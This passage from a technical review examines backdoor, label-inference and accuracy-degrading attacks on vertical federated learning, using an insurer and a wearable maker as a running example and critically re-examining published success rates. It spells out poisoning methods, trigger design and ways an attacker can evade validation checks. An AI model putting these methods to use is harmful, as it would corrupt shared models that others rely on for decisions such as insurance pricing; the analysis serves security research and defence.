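$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h}=\sum_j p_j W_j-W_y.$$

The paper gives the gradient as $W_y$, omitting the sum and the minus sign, but the method still works with the correct gradient. Because the attacker sends the same features each time, the probabilities $p_j$ vary only with the other parties' data, so samples of the same class tend to produce similar gradients.

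The earlier example had weights of (1, 2) for low, (−1, 1) for medium and (2, −1) for high risk. With predictions of (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the gradient for the known low-risk customer is (−0.7, −1.4). Suppose the wearable maker sends that customer's embedding in place of another customer's, and the second customer's clinic records shift the prediction to (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). If the second customer is low risk, the gradient is (−0.5, −1.3), and its cosine similarity to the first gradient is above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity is −0.26 if the second customer is medium risk and −0.37 if high risk. Xuan and colleagues tested five samples per batch and accepted those with a similarity above 0.6.

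This method depends on a simple top model. Adding up to three hidden layers weakened the attack by Xuan and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because the attack then picked more samples of the wrong class. *VILLAIN* held up better, with a success rate above 90% on all six datasets for top models of three to seven layers. A likely reason, which neither team tested, is that hidden layers can turn the gradients of similar samples in different directions, while a bad prediction still tends to produce a large gradient.

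Naseri and colleagues inferred the labels without using gradients. They gave the attacker a small set of labelled samples from outside the training data: 40 each for CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 (a larger image set with the same ten classes), 400 for CIFAR-100, and 100 for Criteo, a dataset of clicks on advertisements. This set-up follows *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, by Fu, Zhang and colleagues. Ordinary training adjusts the bottom model to help predict the labels, so its embeddings begin to separate the classes. The attacker passes its labelled samples through the bottom model, trains a classifier on the resulting embeddings, and uses the classifier to label its training data.

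The attacker has to decide when to stop inferring labels and start poisoning. In 100 rounds of training on CIFAR-10, Naseri and colleagues got a success rate of 35% when they switched after 10 rounds, 85% after 60 and 37% after 90. Switching early was less successful because the inferred labels were inaccurate, and switching late left too little time to teach the model the trigger. They chose the best moment by experiment, which an attacker in a real training run could not do because it gets only one attempt. Their rule of thumb was to switch when the joint model reached about 70% of its final accuracy, but a passive party does not see that figure either.

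Zhao and colleagues found that gradients revealed classes only early in training, whereas embeddings were useless until the bottom model had learned something. Later attacks that cluster gradients or embeddings, i.e. group samples whose vectors lie close together, therefore have to use vectors from the right period of training. The 2026 triggerless attack by Liu and colleagues clusters embeddings recorded during training and can wait until prediction to use them, but an attacker that wants to plant a trigger must have its clusters while training is still under way.

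In their 2026 re-examination of label inference, Liu and colleagues argue that a targeted backdoor requires prior label inference, so backdoors will work less well if inference works less well than researchers had believed. This is plausible for the method of Naseri and colleagues, which relies on the bottom model to separate classes, but it applies less to methods that use gradients. Liu and colleagues note that an attack with direct access to the prediction gradients is largely independent of the assumption they criticise. Their claim that targeted backdoors require label inference is also too strong, since gradient replacement needs one known sample and no inference.

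### Making the model learn the trigger

An attacker who knows which customers are low risk may still fail to plant a backdoor, because those customers' ordinary records already suggest low risk and the model can predict the right label without learning the trigger. To remove this evidence, Xuan and colleagues have the attacker replace the features of each low-risk customer it wants to poison with those of a random person in the same batch, add the trigger and send the result. The insurer's file still lists the customer as low risk. Over hundreds of such customers, the heart rates vary without regard to the label, and the trigger is the only part of the wearable maker's data that consistently goes with it.

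This step raised the attack's success rate on triggered samples from 46% to 95% on CIFAR-10 and from 44% to 93% on ImageNet. But the success rate fell when Xuan and colleagues poisoned more than 3% of the training samples. They suggest that the top model had received so many wrong features from the attacker that it relied more on the other party.

Shen et al. describe the same competition between the trigger and the original features. In LFBA, the attacker switches selected poison samples, which disrupts the learning of the original features and strengthens the trigger's effect. Shen et al. report that this helps plant the backdoor while maintaining accuracy on clean data.

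Bai and colleagues left the true embedding in place and tried to make the top model rely on it more. The attacker raises its own learning rate during normal training, so its bottom model adapts faster than the honest parties' models, and lowers the rate when the poisoning begins. The active party can hardly enforce a learning rate, even if it prescribes one. During training, the attacker also varies the trigger by leaving out some parts at random and multiplying the rest by a factor between 0.6 and 1.2, so that the model does not depend on one exact pattern. At prediction time, it sends the full trigger. In the experiments, the backdoor became stable after two to nine passes through the data.

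The attack by Naseri and colleagues is narrower, because it moves samples from one chosen class, the source, to the target class. Say the wearable maker wants high-risk applicants rated as low risk. It copies the records of some high-risk customers, adds the trigger and looks at the embeddings that its bottom model produces. It then alters the records of some low-risk training customers until their embeddings are close to those of the triggered copies. The insurer trains on the altered customers with their correct label, "low", and the top model learns to give that label to the whole neighbourhood, including high-risk applicants with the trigger. If $B$ is the attacker's bottom model, $x_i^s$ and $x_i^t$ are samples of the source and target classes, and $\delta$ is the trigger, the attacker tries to make

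$$\sum_i \left\lVert B(x_i^s+\delta)-B(x_i^t)\right\rVert^2$$

small while keeping $\delta$ within a size limit.

The paper is inconsistent about which samples the attacker changes. In the passage around the formula, the attacker puts altered source-class samples into the training set, but in the step-by-step description the attacker replaces target-class samples. Only the second version makes sense for a clean-label attack, since an altered high-risk customer would still be labeled "high".

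Naseri and colleagues found that the attack worked better between classes whose embeddings were already close. When the attacker chose the closest pair on CIFAR-10, dogs and cats, the success rate rose from 85% to 89%. Main-task accuracy fell by another point, because making the two classes harder to tell apart also affects unaltered images.

### Triggers in raw features and in embeddings

Xuan and colleagues used a small white square as the trigger for images and an extra word for film reviews. Naseri and colleagues used a saliency map to find where an image most strongly affected the classifier's loss, and put a patch of 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 pixels there. On CIFAR-10, this raised the attack's success rate to 85%, from 62% with random positions. For Criteo, they set half the numerical features to a fixed value outside the normal range. An active party would never see that value, but the attacker's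 bottom model has to turn it into an output that the top model can use.

An embedding trigger avoids this step. In *VILLAIN*, the attacker sends

$$\hat e=e+M\otimes(\beta\Delta),\qquad \Delta=(\delta,\delta,-\delta,-\delta,\dots),$$

where $e$ is the true embedding and $M$ is a mask of ones and zeros that selects the positions to change. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplication position by position, $\beta$ sets the strength, and $\delta$ here is a number, the average standard deviation at the selected positions. If $\delta$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.4, the attacker adds 0.2 to two selected numbers, subtracts 0.2 from the next two, and so on. Bai and colleagues selected the positions where embeddings normally vary most, so that a shift would be harder to notice.

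A bottom model can weaken a trigger placed in the raw features. Suppose the wearable maker hides its trigger in one reading, and its bottom model multiplies that reading by 0.01. Raising the reading by 1 then moves the embedding by only 0.01. Training may increase the weight, but the attacker has to wait. If the attacker adds the trigger directly to the embedding, it controls the exact size of the change, and only the top model needs to learn to link the pattern to the chosen label. Raw features also have natural limits, such as a pixel's maximum brightness or a plausible heart rate, while an embedding can contain almost any number.

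In 2023, Bai and colleagues found that a raw-feature trigger could match an embedding trigger if it was large enough. Raw-feature triggers of size 3 had success rates above 98% on five of their six datasets. On the sixth, ImageNette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet, the success rate was 42% at size 14 and 99% at size 42, compared with 93% for the embedding trigger. In a later comparison on satellite images, Zhao and colleagues found embedding triggers consistently stronger.

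Raw triggers have two advantages over embedding triggers. A person or company other than the attacker can supply them, such as an applicant who knows which pattern of activity to produce on a watch, whereas an embedding trigger works only if the wearable maker interferes during prediction. Raw triggers would also get past a protocol that stopped embedding triggers by enforcing every step of the computation.

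Zhao and colleagues cover three later attacks that use embeddings: LMP and PMP, by J. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), and BackSplitVFL, by He and colleagues (2024). All three fit the trigger to the target class, whereas *VILLAIN* uses the same pattern whatever the target. The attacker starts with known target-class samples and does not infer others. BackSplitVFL also keeps poisoned embeddings within the largest values found in clean ones, but this is a loose limit because an embedding can stay below the maximum and still be very unusual.

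### The success rates that the inventors reported

All three 2023 papers include tests on CIFAR-10 in which two feature-holding parties each have half of every image. Naseri and colleagues poisoned 10% of the target class, which is 1% of the training set because the ten classes are the same size. The other two teams also poisoned 1% of the training set.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack | Attack success rate |
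|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 78.3% | 76.9% | 98.7% |
| Xuan and colleagues | 81.0% | 80.7% | 95.0% |
| Naseri and colleagues | 81% | 77% | 85% |

The results in the table can't be ranked against each other because the teams used different bottom models and top models of different depths. Naseri and colleagues also measured how often triggered images of aeroplanes were classified as cars, while the other attacks were meant to work on samples of any class. Main-task accuracy in all three cases is the share of correct predictions. Bai and colleagues write that their attack lowered it by less than 1%, but on this dataset it fell by 1.4 percentage points in their own results.

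On their other datasets, Xuan and colleagues reported success rates of 93% for ImageNet, 99% for breast tissue images and 99% for IMDB film reviews. Accuracy fell most on the tissue images, by 2.4 points. Naseri and colleagues reported success rates of 78% on CIFAR-100, 74% on CINIC-10 and 79% on Criteo, and accuracy fell by about four points on each. Criteo has only two classes and the clean model was wrong 29% of the time, so some of the samples would have received the target label even without a trigger.

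Bai and colleagues included two financial datasets, which are closer to the insurer's situation than images are. The attack succeeded on 98% of triggered samples on Bank Marketing and 100% on Give-Me-Some-Credit. Samples already in the target class probably do not explain these results. The team attacked each label in turn, so if such samples counted, a trigger with no effect would average 50% on a two-class dataset. One of their weak baselines scored only 9% on Bank Marketing, which suggests that they excluded them.

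The same arithmetic may explain the 52% success rate that Xuan and colleagues measured on the film reviews for gradient replacement, an older attack. The reviews have two classes, so 52% is hardly better than no attack if Xuan and colleagues counted samples already in the target class. They measured success rates of 44% on CIFAR-10, 19% on ImageNet and 99% on the tissue images for the same attack. These figures are exact, whereas the inventors of gradient replacement published only charts, but they come from a team with a competing method. Gradient replacement also reduced ordinary accuracy more than the competing method did, from 81% to 77% on CIFAR-10. Xuan and colleagues blame the random vectors that gradient replacement sends in place of triggered samples.

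It is harder to tell which part of *VILLAIN* made it work. On CIFAR-10, the full attack succeeded on 99% of samples. Success fell to 24% with the same label inference but a simpler trigger, which overwrote part of the embedding with fixed values. With the full trigger but an older inference method, whose selections were right only 68% of the time, success was still 79%. The trigger therefore seems to have mattered more than the accuracy of the labels. But the version with the simpler trigger also lacked the random variation during training, so the trigger alone may not explain the drop to 24%.

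The attack was much less successful with more parties. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of *VILLAIN* was 99% with four parties, 66% with eight and 24% with sixteen. With eight parties, the rate remained high on MNIST but was between 59% and 66% on the other three image datasets, although Bai and colleagues describe success as remaining high with up to eight participants. With sixteen parties, the attacker has only 64 pixels of each CIFAR-10 image and supplies a sixteenth of the top model's input. The share of correct selections in its label inference also fell, from 96% to 65%.

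Naseri and colleagues write that having more participants does not reduce the success rate, but later write that effectiveness decreases as participants are added. Their results support the later statement. With the closest pair of classes on CIFAR-10, the success rate was 89% with two parties and 77% with ten, even though they doubled the share of poisoned samples for the larger group. All three teams concentrated on two parties because they believed real systems usually have few.

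### What the attacker must know, and what "label-free" means

An attacker using the method of Bai and colleagues or Xuan and colleagues must know one sample of the target class. BackSplitVFL and LMP require several. In some versions of HijackVFL, an attack by Qiu and colleagues, the attacker must also see the top model's output probabilities, which a passive party normally does not see.

Zhao and colleagues classify the attack by Naseri and colleagues as requiring knowledge of all the classes, either through labelled samples of each or through their total number. The original experiments suggest that it needs less. Its success rate on CIFAR-10 was 84% when the attacker had labels for only four of the ten classes, against 85% with all ten. The attacker must recognise the source and target classes but can treat the rest as unknown. It therefore still needs labelled examples of at least two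 classes, whereas the other 2023 attacks start from a single sample.

LFBA appears not to need labels or target-class samples. Shen et al. criticise earlier attacks for assuming access to them, and state that LFBA requires no additional label information. The attacker uses the gradients of its embeddings, which reflect the labels, to build a set of samples to poison. However, Zhao and colleagues list target-class labels as a requirement of LFBA in their table of attacks, though elsewhere in the same paper they describe it as an attack that does not assume perfectly labelled samples.

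The two descriptions are compatible if they refer to different stages. The attack is "label-free" in that nobody has to give the attacker a list of labels at the start. But before it can poison anything, the attacker must have a set of samples that mostly share the target label, which it gets from gradients that the active party computed with the true labels. The attack is less effective when this label information is poor. Zhao and colleagues tested this by directly controlling label quality. On a dataset of vehicles, where LFBA worked well, lowering the quality by 20% could cut the success rate by more than 25%.

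Grouping customers by their gradients does not show which group the insurer calls low risk, and neither does reading labels from minus signs. An attacker who wants to force a fixed answer but does not care which one has no need to know this. One who wants cheap insurance for particular people still needs a known customer or some other clue.

Zhao and colleagues propose a method that does not need the clue. The wearable maker would give each group its own trigger, plant all of them, and try each one on new applicants once the model is in use. If applicants with one of the triggers kept getting cheaper policies, the wearable maker would know which group was "low". It would have to learn the outcomes, perhaps from the applicants themselves, and plant several backdoors that do not interfere with each other. Attackers who use the same trigger for every target, as in *VILLAIN*, LFBA and the method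 of Xuan and colleagues, would have to redesign it.

### Cooperating attackers, graphs and encryption

Two colluding parties control more of the top model's input than one and can compare their guesses about labels. Naseri and colleagues tested this with ten parties on CIFAR-10. Two attackers inferred labels separately, settled differences by voting, and split a 5-by-5 trigger between them. The attack success rate was 78.2%, against 77.1% for one attacker with the whole trigger. The gain is small for twice the share of the features, and could be chance without a measure of variation between runs. Main-task accuracy was clearly better, at 80.3% against 77.5%, probably because each attacker altered less of its own data.

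*Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) is devoted to attackers who cooperate, and includes a convergence analysis, which is a mathematical study of whether training still settles down. The textbook form of such an argument treats the poison as an error in each training step. Let $F$ be the ordinary training loss, $w_t$ the weights of all the models after $t$ steps, and $\eta$ the step size. Suppose the poison changes the gradient by at most $b$ in length. If the loss is smooth and the steps are small enough,

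$$F(w_{t+1})\le F(w_t)-\frac{\eta}{2}\lVert\nabla F(w_t)\rVert^2+\frac{\eta}{2}b^2.$$

Adding this up over $T$ steps, with $F^*$ as the lowest possible loss, gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert\nabla F(w_t)\rVert^2\le\frac{2\,(F(w_0)-F^*)}{\eta T}+b^2.$$

In honest training, $b$ is zero and the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the weights approach a point where the loss stops changing. With poisoning, a remainder of up to $b^2$ can persist. If the attackers poison only 1% of the samples, $b$ can be small, in which case training looks almost normal to the insurer. This is consistent with the small drops in accuracy in most of the experiments. The bound covers only the ordinary loss, so it doesn't show whether the trigger works.

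Graph data require a different attack. A graph neural network computes a customer's embedding partly from the records of connected customers, such as people who share an address or send each other money. Bai and colleagues warned in 2023 that *VILLAIN* might not apply to graph data, because the input includes links as well as each customer's own features, and the parties exchange different messages. An attacker can also place a trigger in a customer's links or neighbours, but a trigger on one customer can change the embeddings of others the attacker did not mean to affect. Yang and colleagues presented a backdoor designed for this setting at the IJCAI conference in 2025.

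Encryption blocks some of these methods. If the wearable maker cannot read the gradient for each customer, it cannot compare gradient lengths, as in *VILLAIN*, or directions, as in the attack by Xuan and colleagues. It can still read its own records and, in many encrypted systems, its own bottom model and embeddings. A 2025 attack by Chen and colleagues on encryption-protected training relies on this access. According to Zhao and colleagues, the attacker starts from known target-class samples, infers labels from embeddings, and adds a trigger fitted to the target class to the raw features. To stop such an attacker, the protocol would have to hide the trained bottom model from the party that runs it, as well as encrypt the returned gradients.

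## Experiments that lower accuracy without a chosen label

In their 2022 survey, Liu and colleagues describe three methods for a passive party that only wants to make the insurer's model less accurate. It can add random noise to its features, shift them in the direction that raises the loss, or leave out its embedding altogether. These methods skip most of the work in the attacks described so far, because the attacker doesn't have to find members of a target class or teach the model a trigger.

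### How each attack raises the loss

Noise and missing embeddings need little explanation. The wearable maker adds random numbers to a customer's heart rates before running them through its bottom model, or it sends nothing and the insurer's software puts zeros where the embedding should be. The remaining attack uses the fast gradient sign method, a standard way to fool image classifiers. It changes every feature by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

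$$\Delta x=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x}\right),\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial H}\cdot\frac{\partial H}{\partial x}.$$

The first factor is the returned gradient, and the wearable maker can work out the second from its own bottom model.

Suppose a linear bottom model with weights (2, −1) turns two features into the one-number embedding $2x_1-x_2$. The returned gradient is 0.3 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The gradient for the features is then 0.3 × (2, −1) = (0.6, −0.3). Its signs are plus and minus, so the features move by (0.1, −0.1). The embedding moves by 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, and the loss rises by about 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The rise is approximate because the gradient is the slope only at the starting point.

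Random noise of the same size is much weaker, so noise has to be large to do harm. If the wearable maker picked the two signs at random, the loss would change by about +0.09, +0.03, −0.03 or −0.09 with equal probability, for an average of zero. The difference grows with the number of features. With 100 features that all have weights of size 1, the gradient signs move the embedding by 10, while random signs typically move it by about 1, and half the time in the direction that helps the insurer.

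The gradient-sign attack needs less knowledge than a targeted attack because the returned gradient already points towards higher loss. In an earlier example with a fixed top model, the wearable maker received (0.2, 0.5, −0.7) for a high-risk customer. To get this customer rated as low risk, it would have to know which position stands for "low". If any wrong answer will do, it only has to raise the first two numbers of its embedding and lower the third. This also works with a trainable top model, where the signs no longer identify the class but still give the direction in which the loss rises. The survey lists no extra information needed for any of its non-targeted attacks, whereas gradient replacement needs at least one known label.

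However, the insurer computes the gradient from an embedding that the wearable maker has already sent, so the wearable maker can use it only when the same customer comes up again, typically one full pass through the data later. It gets no gradient for a new applicant. Encrypting the returned gradients also hides their signs. But encryption does not stop a party from withholding its embedding, and the survey lists the missing-feature attack as effective even against protocols that hide everything except the trained models.

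### Corruption in training and at prediction

The survey assigns noise, gradient signs and missing embeddings to the training phase, but the same false messages can do far more harm after training. A small calculation shows why. Suppose the insurer needs a quantity $s$ that only the wearable maker can supply, with an average of zero and a variance of 1. The wearable maker sends $s$ plus random noise of variance $v$, and a linear top model multiplies what it receives by a weight $w$. The average squared error is

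$$(1-w)^2+w^2v.$$

Training finds the weight that minimizes this error, $w=1/(1+v)$, which leaves an error of $v/(1+v)$. With $v=4$, the weight falls to 0.2 and the error is 0.8. However much noise the wearable maker adds, the error stays below 1, the error the insurer would get by ignoring this partner ($w=0$).

If the wearable maker is honest throughout training, the weight settles at 1. If it then adds the same noise to new applicants' data, the error is 4, five times as large. The top model cannot learn to rely less on the wearable maker because the weights are already fixed. The error has no upper limit, since $v$ can be arbitrarily large.

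The damage from steady corruption thus depends on how well the other parties' features predict the label without the attacker's. If the clinic's records nearly determine an applicant's risk, losing the wearable maker's data barely lowers the insurer's accuracy. But if only heart rates separate medium from high risk, the insurer can no longer tell those two apart. This limit on the damage assumes that the attacker behaves the same way during and after training, and that the top model is trainable. If the top model is a fixed sum, the insurer has no weight to reduce, and the honest parties can only outweigh the bad embeddings by making their own larger.

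At prediction time, a missing embedding leaves the decision to the other parties, while a noisy one can override them. In the first example of a prediction, the three embeddings added up to (1.0, 1.0, 2.0), and the model correctly predicted high risk with a probability of 58%. Without the wearable maker's contribution of (0.2, 0.1, 1.0), the total is (0.8, 0.9, 1.0), and the model still predicts high risk, but with a probability of only 37%. If noise turns the contribution into (1.7, −0.3, −0.2), the total is (2.5, 0.6, 0.8), and the model predicts low risk with a probability of 75%. A row of zeros may be more harmful in a trainable top model, because training may not have included any.

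### Noise and missing features in VFLAIR

Few studies have measured non-targeted attacks in vertical federated learning. The survey cites earlier work on the gradient-sign attack but gives no figures, and most later experiments concern planted labels or stolen data. The three sets of results below cover different tasks and stages and use different measures, so their effect sizes are not comparable.

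In *VFLAIR*, a software library and benchmark, Zou, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested noise and missing features on systems with one active and one passive party. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and NUS-WIDE, with a fixed softmax as the top model. One appendix groups both attacks with those made during training, but the experimental settings place them at prediction time. For the noise attack, the passive party added normal noise, written N(0, 2), to 1% of the test samples. For the missing-feature attack, the team replaced a quarter of the passive party's embeddings with zeros. They measured damage as the accuracy on all samples minus the accuracy on the attacked ones.

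The gap for missing features was below 0.1, and Zou and colleagues call the attack "quite weak". If the affected samples were typical, a gap of 0.1 would mean that accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points on those samples and by about 3 on the whole test set, because only a quarter of the embeddings were missing. Ordinary accuracy on MNIST was 97.2%, so the active party's half of the image was enough to classify at least 84% of the digits correctly.

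The paper gives the results for noise only in charts, but its scores for defences allow a rough estimate. A defence's score against one attack is $1/(1+D)$, where $D$ is the root mean square of the attack's remaining gap and the loss of ordinary accuracy. The tables average this score over noise and missing features. On MNIST, the weakest setting of one defence has an average of 0.816. If a defence that weak changed neither ordinary accuracy nor the small effect of missing features, the gap for noisy samples would have been between about 0.61 and 0.82. The system would then have classified only 15% to 36% of the noisy digits correctly, far fewer than it could have using only the other party's half of each image. The same calculation gives a gap of 0.54 to 0.74 on NUS-WIDE and at most about 0.36 on CIFAR-10, where the scores vary more from one weak defence to another.

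An insurer that checked only overall accuracy would notice very little of this, because noise on 1% of applicants can lower that figure by at most one percentage point, even if the model gets all of them wrong.

### One changed link in a graph

In a graph-based system, the attacker can change a customer's connections instead of the customer's features. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Graph-Fraudster*, imagined a dishonest lending platform that adds a false transaction so that a credit agency misjudges a borrower. Their attack acts on a finished model and changes a single link for each target. The attacker receives no gradients, so it has to build a substitute for the top model:

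- It trains a small network to guess the other parties' embeddings, adjusting the guesses until the real top model returns the same probabilities for them as for the true embeddings.
- It trains a copy of the top model on the guessed embeddings and the real probabilities. It then applies the fast gradient sign method to the copy, which gives it an embedding that should produce a wrong answer.
- It looks for the link in its own graph whose addition or removal would bring the target's real embedding closest to that harmful one.

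Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the top model's structure and can query the model without limit. The first step requires more access than this, because the attacker submits guessed embeddings for every party, whereas a wearable maker in an ordinary system submits only its own. The researchers also adjust the guessing network by passing errors back through the top model, but do not explain how an attacker could do this without the model's weights.

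The team tested the attack on four citation networks of scientific papers and one network of political blogs. Two parties each held half of the links and half of any features. The accuracies below are averages over ten random divisions of the data, for the most common of the three kinds of graph neural network tested. The middle column shows a simple baseline attack, which links the target to a random node that the model puts in another class.

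| Dataset | No attack | One random link | Graph-Fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 71.9% | 66.3% | 43.5% |
| Cora_ML | 80.9% | 76.6% | 48.0% |
| Citeseer | 62.9% | 56.2% | 37.6% |
| Pol.Blogs | 92.3% | 83.5% | 71.3% |
| Pubmed | 71.8% | 64.5% | 34.4% |

Pubmed has three classes, so an accuracy of 34.4% is about what guessing would achieve. The political blogs dataset lost the least accuracy, probably because each blog has nearly 14 links on average, compared with between one and two for a paper in Citeseer, so one more link changes little.

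The damage generally shrank as the number of parties grew. In these tests, every party kept the whole graph and only the features were divided. On Pubmed with six parties, changing a single link had almost no effect. Citeseer was an exception, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the attacker's contribution. They measured this by running the top model on each party's embeddings alone and dividing the attacker's accuracy by the sum of all parties' accuracies. With six parties on Citeseer, the random division of features gave the attacker a larger contribution, and the attack became stronger again. The number of parties therefore matters less than how well the honest parties can predict without the attacker. An insurer with five partners is still vulnerable if one of them supplies most of the useful information.

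Yang and colleagues note that RVFR and CoPur, which defend models that use ordinary features by trying to purify corrupted embeddings, can't be applied directly to graphs, where the embeddings of connected nodes depend on each other.

### Swapping embeddings during training

The clearest results for corruption during training are in *Breaking Cross-View Associations* (Tasneem, 2026), a three-page conference paper. It describes untargeted corruption as uncommon in research on vertical federated learning and proposes an attack that gets around the top model's ability to give less weight to a malicious party's embeddings. The attacker sorts its samples into clusters that roughly match the classes. During training, it sends embeddings from the most distant cluster instead of the correct ones, but at prediction time it sends the correct ones.

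In the insurer's case, the wearable maker would send embeddings typical of high-risk people for its low-risk customers, and the reverse. Because the swap is consistent, the embeddings still help to predict the label, and the top model learns the reversed relationship instead of ignoring them. In the calculation with the quantity $s$, this corresponds to an attacker that sends $-s$ throughout training. The top model learns a weight of −1 and makes no error. When the attacker then sends the true $s$, the error rises to 4, whereas ignoring this partner would have given an error of only 1.

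With two parties, accuracy under the attack was 42.3% on MNIST, 45.7% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and 65.6% on UCI-HAR (phone sensor readings from people in motion). Tasneem gives no accuracy for the same systems without an attack, so the exact loss is unknown. It must be large on MNIST, though, because the two-party system in *VFLAIR* reached 97%. Tasneem also reports 46.0% for what seems to be the same attack on MNIST, without explaining the difference.

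When the attacker exchanged embeddings between random samples, MNIST accuracy was 88.7%. Randomly swapped embeddings carry no information about the label, so the top model could learn to rely on the other party. Swaps between randomly chosen clusters lowered accuracy to 71.7%, and swaps with the most distant cluster lowered it further. This order fits the argument about consistency, but the paper does not report how many samples each version replaced, and differences in that number could explain part of the result.

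This attack does need labels to form its clusters, so Tasneem gave the attacker a small labelled dataset. MNIST accuracy was 78.2% when the attacker had labels for 0.5% of the data and 31.1% when it had labels for 10%. A passive party can raise the loss on one customer without knowing any labels, but labels apparently help it do lasting harm to a model that can adapt, just as they help an attacker with a target. It might get them through label inference, which the paper did not test.

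### Why the damage shows and the culprit may not

Suppose the insurer checks its model on a validation set of 1,000 customers and the model normally gets about 880 (88%) right. Chance alone moves this figure by about one percentage point, so a fall to 80% would be unmistakable. A backdoor can pass this check because few validation customers, if any, carry the trigger, but a non-targeted attacker is trying to reduce the accuracy that the insurer measures. Such an attacker can stay hidden by limiting the attack, for example by adding noise to only 1% of applicants, but this does little harm.

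An attacker can get around this by behaving differently at different times. Validation also needs the wearable maker's embeddings. If the wearable maker can tell validation customers from new applicants, for example because the validation customers are on the list that the parties matched before training, it can send good embeddings for the first group and noise for the second. In a swapping attack, it would keep swapping during validation. The model would appear sound until the insurer used it on real applicants.

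After noticing the drop in accuracy, the insurer still has to find which partner caused it. Individual messages may look normal. Tasneem ran an anomaly detector on the swapped embeddings, and it flagged at most 1.5% of them, because each was a genuine embedding that belonged to someone else. The insurer could instead repeat the validation several times, each time setting a different partner's embeddings to zero. If accuracy rises when the wearable maker's embeddings are set to zero, those embeddings were lowering it.

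That test shows which partner is responsible, but not whether it is malicious. Faulty sensors produce noise, and an error in matching customer records has the same effect as a random swap. A partner may also add noise to protect privacy. In one of the defences in *VFLAIR*, the passive party adds noise to its outputs so that the active party cannot reconstruct the passive party's customer data.

It is even harder to tell whether missing data is an attack. According to Yao, Xu and Li (2025), in *X-VFL*, standard systems allow no missing features. Real data rarely meet that condition. Valdeira, Wang and Chi (2025), in *Vertical Federated Learning with Missing Features During Training and Inference*, note that for many samples only some of the parties have their share of the features, and that a party may leave after training. An insurer that treated every gap as an attack would accuse many honest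 partners. It can instead train a model that tolerates gaps, which would also reduce the harm if a partner deliberately refused to send embeddings.

### What a passive party could gain

A business partner has no obvious reason to spoil a model that it helped to build. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that the parties usually come from different industries, such as a bank and a retailer, and so tend to collaborate rather than compete. Under many proposed schemes for dividing the proceeds, each party's share also depends on how much its data improve the model's performance, so a wearable maker that sent noise would lower its own income.

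A scheme that rewards influence on each prediction gives an attacker a reason to make its own data decide the result, with lower accuracy as a side effect. The adversarial dominating inputs of Pang and colleagues are an example. *Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Vertical Federated Learning* describes similar inputs, and *Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Graph-based Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "contribution-monopoly" inputs for the equivalent in graph data.

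When a model has only two classes, a non-targeted attack can also serve an attacker who wants a specific label. Chen and colleagues imagine a lending platform that wants bad borrowers to get good ratings, but their method only pushes the prediction away from the true class. With five classes, the borrower could end up in any of the other four. If the model only accepts or refuses, misclassifying a borrower it should refuse means accepting them, which is what the platform wants.

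## Attacks made only at prediction time

A passive party can follow the protocol throughout training and still control the model's predictions afterwards, because the insurer needs an embedding from the wearable maker for every new applicant. A participant in horizontal federated learning cannot do this.

The insurer also has no second source for that embedding. *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares this to the Byzantine generals problem, in which commanders must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. Agreement is possible only if fewer than a third of them are traitors. When there are only two parties and their data point to different answers, nobody can tell which one is lying. Extra partners help the insurer less than extra generals would, because the clinic holds different facts about the applicant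 and cannot confirm the heart rates.

### Inputs that override the other parties

The adversarial dominating inputs of Pang and colleagues fix the prediction almost regardless of what the other party sends. Logistic regression shows why such inputs exist. The model adds the attacker's score $a$ to the honest party's score $b$ and turns the total into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b)}}.$$

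Suppose $b$ lies between −3 and 3 for every applicant. If $a$ is 0, the probability ranges from 5% to 95%, so the honest party's data determine the outcome. If $a$ is 8, the probability ranges from 99.3% to 99.998%, so the honest party's data hardly matter.

Pang and colleagues prove that, for any chosen limit, there is an input that brings the variance of the output below it, provided that the attacker's weights are not all zero and its inputs can be arbitrarily large. For neural networks, the proof assumes a top model with a single layer. The proof also pushes the target label's score down to zero, so it shows that the score can be made constant but not that the model will predict the target label. Their experiments are better evidence that it will.

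The attacker in the main experiments sees the joint predictions but not the other party's model or training data. It also needs about 20 test records for which it knows the other party's data. In Pang and colleagues' example, a few colluding users submit these records to the other party, a bank, along with slightly altered copies. The difference between the predictions for a record and its altered copy shows how much the bank's data still affect the result. The attacker goes through the records one by one, adjusting its own input to make the target label more likely and the bank's influence smaller. About 20 records are enough because the adjustments for different records point in similar directions. On MNIST, a combination of the five main directions fixed the label for more than 80% of the other party's inputs.

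The tests used two parties and six datasets. In the results below, the attacker kept its changes within each feature's normal variance. The "average share" is the proportion of the other party's test inputs that received the same chosen label. An attacker's input passes if that share is at least 95%. On VQA, where one party holds pictures and the other asks questions about them, a picture passes only if it determines the answer to all of its questions.

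| Dataset | Average share, unaltered inputs | Average share, altered inputs | Altered inputs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE | 38.9% | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| Credit | 82.4% | 93.9% | 54.1% |
| Vehicle | 40.7% | 83.1% | 87.1% |
| MNIST | 47.5% | 85.8% | 33.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| VQA v2.0 | 38.8% | 63.7% | 10.9% |

The average share is closer than the pass rate to the attack success rate in other studies. By this measure, the attack added little on Credit, a two-class dataset on which an ordinary input already led to the same label 82% of the time. Without the limit on changes, the pass rate rose to 79% on MNIST and 99% on Credit.

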